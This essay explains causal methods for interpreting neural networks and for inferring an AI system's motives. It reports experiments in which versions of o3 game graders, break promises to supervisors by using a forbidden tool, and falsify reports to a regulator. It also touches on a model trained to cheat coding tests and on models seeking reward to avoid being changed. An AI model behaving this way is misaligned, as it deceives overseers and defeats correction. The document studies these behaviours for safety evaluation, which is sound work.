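| *b* + *c* | 15 | doesn't fit | fits | fits |
| *a* × *b* | 18 | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | fits |

In the last row, the mapping between neurons and variables performs the multiplication. It calculates the product from N₁ and N₃, finds the *b* that would produce it, and changes N₁ accordingly. This requires N₃, which the network itself does not use.

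### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is very general. If the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it, with perfect agreement on all interchange interventions. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
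- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Copying part of a layer's state into another run usually creates a combination that no real input produces. The mapping has to turn this combination back into activations. If the mapping is unrestricted, these can be any activations, including ones that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The second assumption ensures that the activations contain enough information to work out the prediction, and the third ensures that suitable activations exist.

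The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a mapping. In practice, researchers start with a proposed algorithm and train the mapping to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. Sutter and colleagues did this with three kinds of mapping: single neurons, rotations (a restricted form of weighted sums) and nonlinear mappings that are themselves neural networks.

In Sutter and colleagues' first task, a network had to decide, given four items, whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. One proposed algorithm works out the two equalities separately and then compares them. With rotations as the mapping, its accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the two answers. With nonlinear mappings, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and this apparent finding disappeared.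 The most complex mapping got above 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. Another algorithm, whose middle step just copies the first item, stayed at around 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping networks were too small to handle it.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the answer. Of the models tested, those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Yet nonlinear mappings could fit the algorithm to all of them, and the fit was perfect for untrained models of every size.

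The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a mapping with eight layers fitted the model almost perfectly throughout training, and even before training began. Rotations, which are simpler, came close to a perfect fit only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. A good fit with a rotation, unlike one with the eight-layer mapping, therefore seems to reveal something about what the model has learned.

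### Restricting the mapping and changing the inputs

This suggests allowing only simple mappings. In the small network, *a* + *b* still fits if we allow only rotations, but *b* + *c* doesn't. But nobody has a principled way to choose which mappings to allow. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly, and a researcher who allows only rotations may miss those concepts.

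Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes. A powerful probe can learn to compute an answer that isn't readily available in the layer, while a weak one can miss information that is there. Some proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or reporting its complexity alongside its accuracy, but Sutter and colleagues say this never settled the argument.

A practical precaution is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. If the untrained copy also gets 100%, the score is no evidence that training produced the proposed algorithm. This check is as easy as comparing a causal discovery method with *sortnregress*, and it can likewise show that a high score means less than it seems to.

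Another reply is that a mapping that exploits details of particular activations should fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof involves extreme overfitting and guarantees nothing about unseen inputs. But they measured their accuracies on held-out examples, so testing on new sentences of the same kind is not strict enough. A mapping trained on sentences with two names would be more convincing if it also worked for stories with three, or for another language.

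### Many explanations for one small network

Even if we allow only single neurons and groups of them as variables, more than one explanation can fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute the exclusive or of two bits, *x* and *y*. It had two layers of three neurons each between input and output. There are many ways to do this calculation. One is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether either *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, or *y* is 1 and *x* is 0.

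Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is deleted. They then tried to assign each neuron in a circuit a logical operation consistent with its activations. Each circuit allowed about 536 such assignments on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

They also started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that pass the interchange test. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, some for each algorithm.

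As the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four operations. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many things with the same neurons. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

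Some of these explanations conflict less than one might think from the totals. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different neurons. But both may be correct if the network contains a backup, because either group of neurons can produce the answer by itself. Two different accounts of what the same neuron computes are harder to reconcile.

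If several explanations predict a network's behaviour equally well, it may not matter which one is true. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and suggest that researchers say what they want an explanation for. For example, the three algorithms for adding numbers give the same answer to every sum but predict different effects from changes inside the network, so the choice between them matters to someone who wants to edit the network.

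In these experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, so this rule is not enough if we need a single explanation. A stricter standard would require researchers to account for the parts of the network they leave out as well as those they include.

### The dispute about neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had abandoned single neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that one can describe a language model's calculations with as few neurons as learned features. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) had reported that in AlexNet, an older image model, the directions in which activations varied most were more complete and easier to understand than the neurons.

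The claim that attracted the most attention came from Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, now thinks it responds to V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature.

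Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main role when positive and negative activations were counted separately. Another 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

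In 2023, a project started by Cammarata found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. As thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything*, that figure is not directly comparable with the newer one, and it came from a different model, GPT-2 XL. When Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and examined 500 random neurons with newer tools, about 70% had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. So a newer model can't fully explain the increase, though a more generous standard might explain part of it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he still sees unrelated meanings in several of the examples and considers the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

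Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as "one thing". The pigeon example had the same difficulty, because "red" and "scarlet" both described what made it peck.

One way to make the question more precise is to group a neuron's activations by their effects, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research for Anthropic. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron's output makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

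They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so people can understand them individually, but no single neuron is the variable for that fact.

The number of neurons needed could be a problem in larger models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the tested parts of a Qwen model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models with the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

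There is now fairly good evidence that neurons are useful variables, but using them doesn't make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues assigned each logical operation to a single neuron and still found over 45,000 interpretations of one network.

### Safety claims based on internal explanations

Suppose a developer claims that a model won't deceive its users, because researchers have found an internal variable for deception and its value stays low. A probe alone would be weak support, since the model might not use the information the probe detects. Interventions could show that raising the variable makes the model deceive people and lowering it makes the model honest. The developer should also say what kind of mapping the researchers allowed and how well the same method did on an untrained model.

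Even a good result would not show that deception always involves this variable. Cammarata suspects that "deception" covers several smaller mechanisms that differ in ways that matter for safety. A single measure of deception could then be like total cholesterol, where people with the same reading can have very different risks.

Hindustan Times reports that Nanda doubts anyone can guarantee a complete picture from the meanings of separate neurons. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The small rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues found is also an average over a lot of text, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would hardly affect it. It is therefore much easier to find evidence that a mechanism matters than evidence that nothing else does.

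For this reason, internal explanations are currently more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models did worse on cybersecurity questions, which could mean that the knowledge was gone or that something blocked access to it. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

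## An AI system's motives: behaviour records and experiments

Most people who rely on an AI system can't inspect or edit its neurons. They have only a record of what it has done, and they want to know why it acts that way and what it will do in new situations. Even for a simple driving program, they can infer the wrong reason from the record.

### The brake light

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two programs that learn to drive from a camera inside a car. The first program's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second program's images are the same, but with the dashboard covered. Both learn to imitate the recordings closely, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to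 brake when the brake light is on.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver brakes on ten occasions for ten moments each. The camera shows the light on if the driver was braking a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only at the start of each occasion and just after its end. That makes 20 mistakes, so the rule matches the driver 98% of the time. Recognising pedestrians is harder and might match the driver only 97% of the time, so training would favour the light. But when the program drives, it never brakes, because it brakes only if the light is on and the light comes on only after it has braked.

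Testing on more recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because a human driver still brakes for pedestrians in them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the danger on the road as a common cause that makes the driver brake and turns on the light. Once the program takes over, the danger no longer turns on the light.

The car was an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues found the same effect in five simulated tasks, including three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without information about the expert's previous action. In the games, a number in the corner of the screen showed that action. The networks given this information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more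 accurately than the other network but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving simulation. Adding the car's recent path to the program's input improved its predictions of the expert's actions. But the program then drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied a lot between runs.

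The extra information would do no harm if the program ignored the right inputs, but it may be impossible to tell from the recordings which ones those are. In one of the tasks, a car has to climb out of a valley. Its previous state and the previous action almost completely determine its present state. Once we know these, the present state adds almost nothing to a prediction of the expert's next action, so the PC algorithm would wrongly conclude that the expert ignores the car's present state. Faithfulness fails here because the car obeys fixed laws of motion, not because of a numerical coincidence.

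De Haan and colleagues used experiments to address this. They trained one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the inputs, then let it act with different subsets and kept the subset that scored best. In the two tasks without images, this found the right inputs within tens of trial runs. It worked less well when they replaced the inputs of the valley task with mixtures, like C and D in the particle example. Every input then contained part of the previous action, so the network couldn't ignore that action without losing useful information. Researchers are still looking for other remedies. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses data on where people look.

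### Two motives with the same record

The brake-light program fails as soon as it drives, but other systems can do the right thing for the wrong reason for a long time.

AI companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader mostly gives high scores to what users want, such as code that works. In those cases, a model that tries to serve users behaves just like one that tries to get high scores.

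Bayes' rule shows how much a record should change our minds:

odds after = odds before × P(record | serves users) / P(record | serves the grader).

Suppose that the grader rewards what users want in every episode, and that a model that serves users and a model that serves the grader would each succeed 95% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that the model serves users by 0.95/0.95 = 1, and each failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.05 = 1. Someone who starts with odds of 99 to 1 will still have those odds after a million episodes.

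Now suppose the grader's tests sometimes contain a mistake, so that only wrong code passes. In these episodes, a model that serves users writes the right code 90% of the time, and one that serves the grader does so 20% of the time. Right code multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and wrong code by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. If the model writes the right code in one such episode and the wrong code in four, the odds become

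99 × 4.5 × (1/8)⁴ ≈ 0.11,

or about 9 to 1 that it serves the grader. These five episodes tell us more than the other million.

The calculation includes only two hypotheses and assumes that the model takes the conflict at face value. A model might instead suspect that researchers staged the conflict as a test, and that the real grader will reward it for siding with users. A model that serves the grader would then side with users too, so the episode would not help us distinguish the hypotheses. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, quote a model that did decide to favour users because it expected graders to reward that.

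Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which provides useful but incomplete evidence of their motives. On tests designed to reveal an interest in graders, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted this way without mentioning graders in its reasoning.

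### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They used four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

They trained two copies of the same version on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. One copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI system behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, the researchers define the "grader gap" as

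rate of a style when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't − rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't.

In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that others wanted the same, so the researchers added a second party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must agree with EU law. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes could assume that users like the same style and adopt it to please them.

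The researchers compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law in pairs, using three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each version of o3 for these comparisons. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whichever party it was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on two other sets of tasks.

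A further experiment tested honesty in two copies of the model. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table compares the results with the behaviour expected from each of three simple motives.

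| | Breaks promise if grader wants completion and leadership wants honesty | Breaks promise if grader wants honesty and leadership wants completion | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases only the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| Pleases only the leadership | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| Always finishes the task | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | +78 |

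The late version is much closer to the first row than the early one is. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this copy's training was less effective. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. That version's average grader gap on one choice of style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

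This is good evidence that the late version's behaviour depended more on what it had learned about the grader. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Later versions might also have learned the documents better or remembered them more often. The researchers checked and found that none of these explanations fitted. Better learning alone would probably have widened the gaps between the other parties too.

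### Is a motive a well-defined variable?

Højmark and colleagues define "reward-seeking" as how much a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour, and they measure it only for particular kinds of task. This definition is precise enough to compare two versions of a model on the same tasks. But those beliefs might affect a model's behaviour when it writes code and not when it chats, so there may be no single answer to whether the model is reward-seeking.

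The definition also groups together motives that could lead to very different behaviour. One model might want a high score for its own sake. Another might want it only to stop its developers from changing it in a way that would interfere with some other goal. Both would have a large grader gap. If they learned that nobody would ever grade or change them again, the second would be free to pursue its other goal, while the first model's behaviour is hard to predict. Total cholesterol has the same defect, because it combines LDL and HDL cholesterol, which are related to heart disease in different ways.

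Changing a belief can be an ambiguous intervention too. The documents seem to have changed more than what the model believed about the grader. After the extra training, both copies of the early version of o3 broke their promises much less often, whatever they had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made both copies more honest. Comparing the two copies cancels out only the side effects that are the same for both.

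The result also depends on which parties the researchers included. OpenAI's published rules for its models might influence o3 more than the grader does, but they weren't among the four. The experiment can therefore show that the grader had more influence than the leadership, but not that pleasing the grader was the model's main aim.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Højmark and colleagues set a model's beliefs to study its motives. If we already know an agent's goals, we can sometimes infer its beliefs from its choices instead. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

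Their method of proof can be applied to the earlier wet pavement example by adding a robot that decides each morning whether to put up a sign warning that the pavement is wet. The robot scores a point if the sign is up when the pavement is wet or down when it is dry. Its best policy is to put up the sign when the chance of a wet pavement is above one half. We tell the robot about any change to its environment, but it gets no chance to practise.

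Suppose we tell it that we will make it rain with probability *q*, and otherwise keep the pavement dry with a cover. The chance of a wet pavement is then

*q* × P(wet | do(rain)).

We try different values of *q* and find that the robot puts up the sign only when *q* is above 0.58. At *q* = 0.58 the chance must be one half, so P(wet | do(rain)) = 0.5/0.58 ≈ 0.86.

Next, we tell the robot that we will prevent rain with probability *q*, and otherwise wet the pavement with a hose. If the robot takes the sign down when *q* rises above 0.77, a similar calculation gives P(wet | do(no rain)) ≈ 0.35. The two probabilities differ, so rain affects the pavement. We have learned this just by watching the robot's choices, and the robot must have had this information to make them.

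The same approach works for longer chains of causes. As the Alignment Forum's *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains, an agent needs to know how the direct causes of its score affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and so on. If it always makes the best choice, its choices determine the whole causal graph of the variables that affect its score, along with their probabilities. If it does slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak arrows may be missing. The theorem has several conditions:

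- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score. A sign doesn't wet the pavement.
- No single decision is best in all circumstances.
- The variables include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.
- The agent copes with changes to every variable, including random mixtures of changes.
- We know how the agent's score depends on its decision and on these variables.
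- There are no exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much the score varies but not its average.

This doesn't contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because we watch the agent's choices under interventions. The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such an agent. If several causal graphs fit the training data, and some change calls for different decisions under each, the agent can't reliably choose well after that change.

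Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's choices contain the causal information. The agent need not have a separate part that represents rain or pavements. No real agent copes with every possible change, but Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal some causal relations.

Later work removes some of the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, allow the agent's actions to affect its environment, as a factory robot's do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with goals that take several steps. They show how to recover the probability *P* that an action leads to a given result. If the agent can handle sequences of *n* goals, and its chance of success is always at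 least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 if *n* is 11 and about 0.07 if *n* is 101. One can recover nothing from an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of each action. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this line of research.

All the calculations above start from a known goal, so we can't use them to infer a motive. Suppose the robot puts up its sign when the true chance of a wet pavement is 35%. It might wrongly believe that the chance is above one half. Or it might know the true chance but treat a missing sign as three times as bad as a needless one, and so should put up the sign whenever the chance is above 25%. Both explanations fit that choice, so we can't identify the robot's goal from it without knowing its beliefs, or vice versa.

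### What a good record supports

Knowing an agent's goal, and that its beliefs about familiar conditions are correct, may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to do well, and it knows exactly how its two treatments work in its usual patients. It is about to treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows how many patients do well under each of two causal models the AI might have learned.

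| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models fit the AI's record equally well, but with the second drug, the first model leads the AI to choose B and the second model leads it to choose A. Only 40% of the usual patients had good blood pressure, so nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were good. Of all patients on treatment A, 20% had good blood pressure and did well. With the second drug, A could therefore work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and B for 40% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either choice.

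Now suppose that 90% of the usual patients had good blood pressure. If 40% of all patients on A had good blood pressure and did well, and 80% of all patients on B did too, the ranges would be 40–50% for A and 80–90% for B. We could then be sure that the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues give a general formula for when a record rules out a choice in this way, which is more likely when the new condition was already common. They also show that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its decisions fair or harmful.

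A clean record supports predictions about similar episodes. If a model has behaved well in all of 3,000 episodes, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.1% of episodes of that kind. This is true whatever its motive, as long as later episodes come from the same mixture of situations and the model doesn't change.

But "the same mixture of situations" has to include what the model believes about those situations. The copy of late o3 that had learned that the grader rewards honesty broke its promise in only 9% of episodes, while the other copy, given the same tasks, broke its promise in 87%. A tester who saw only the first copy might have concluded that late o3 usually keeps its word. Running more episodes with that copy would only have made the 9% estimate more precise. To discover the higher rate, the tester would have had to change what the model believed about the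 grader.
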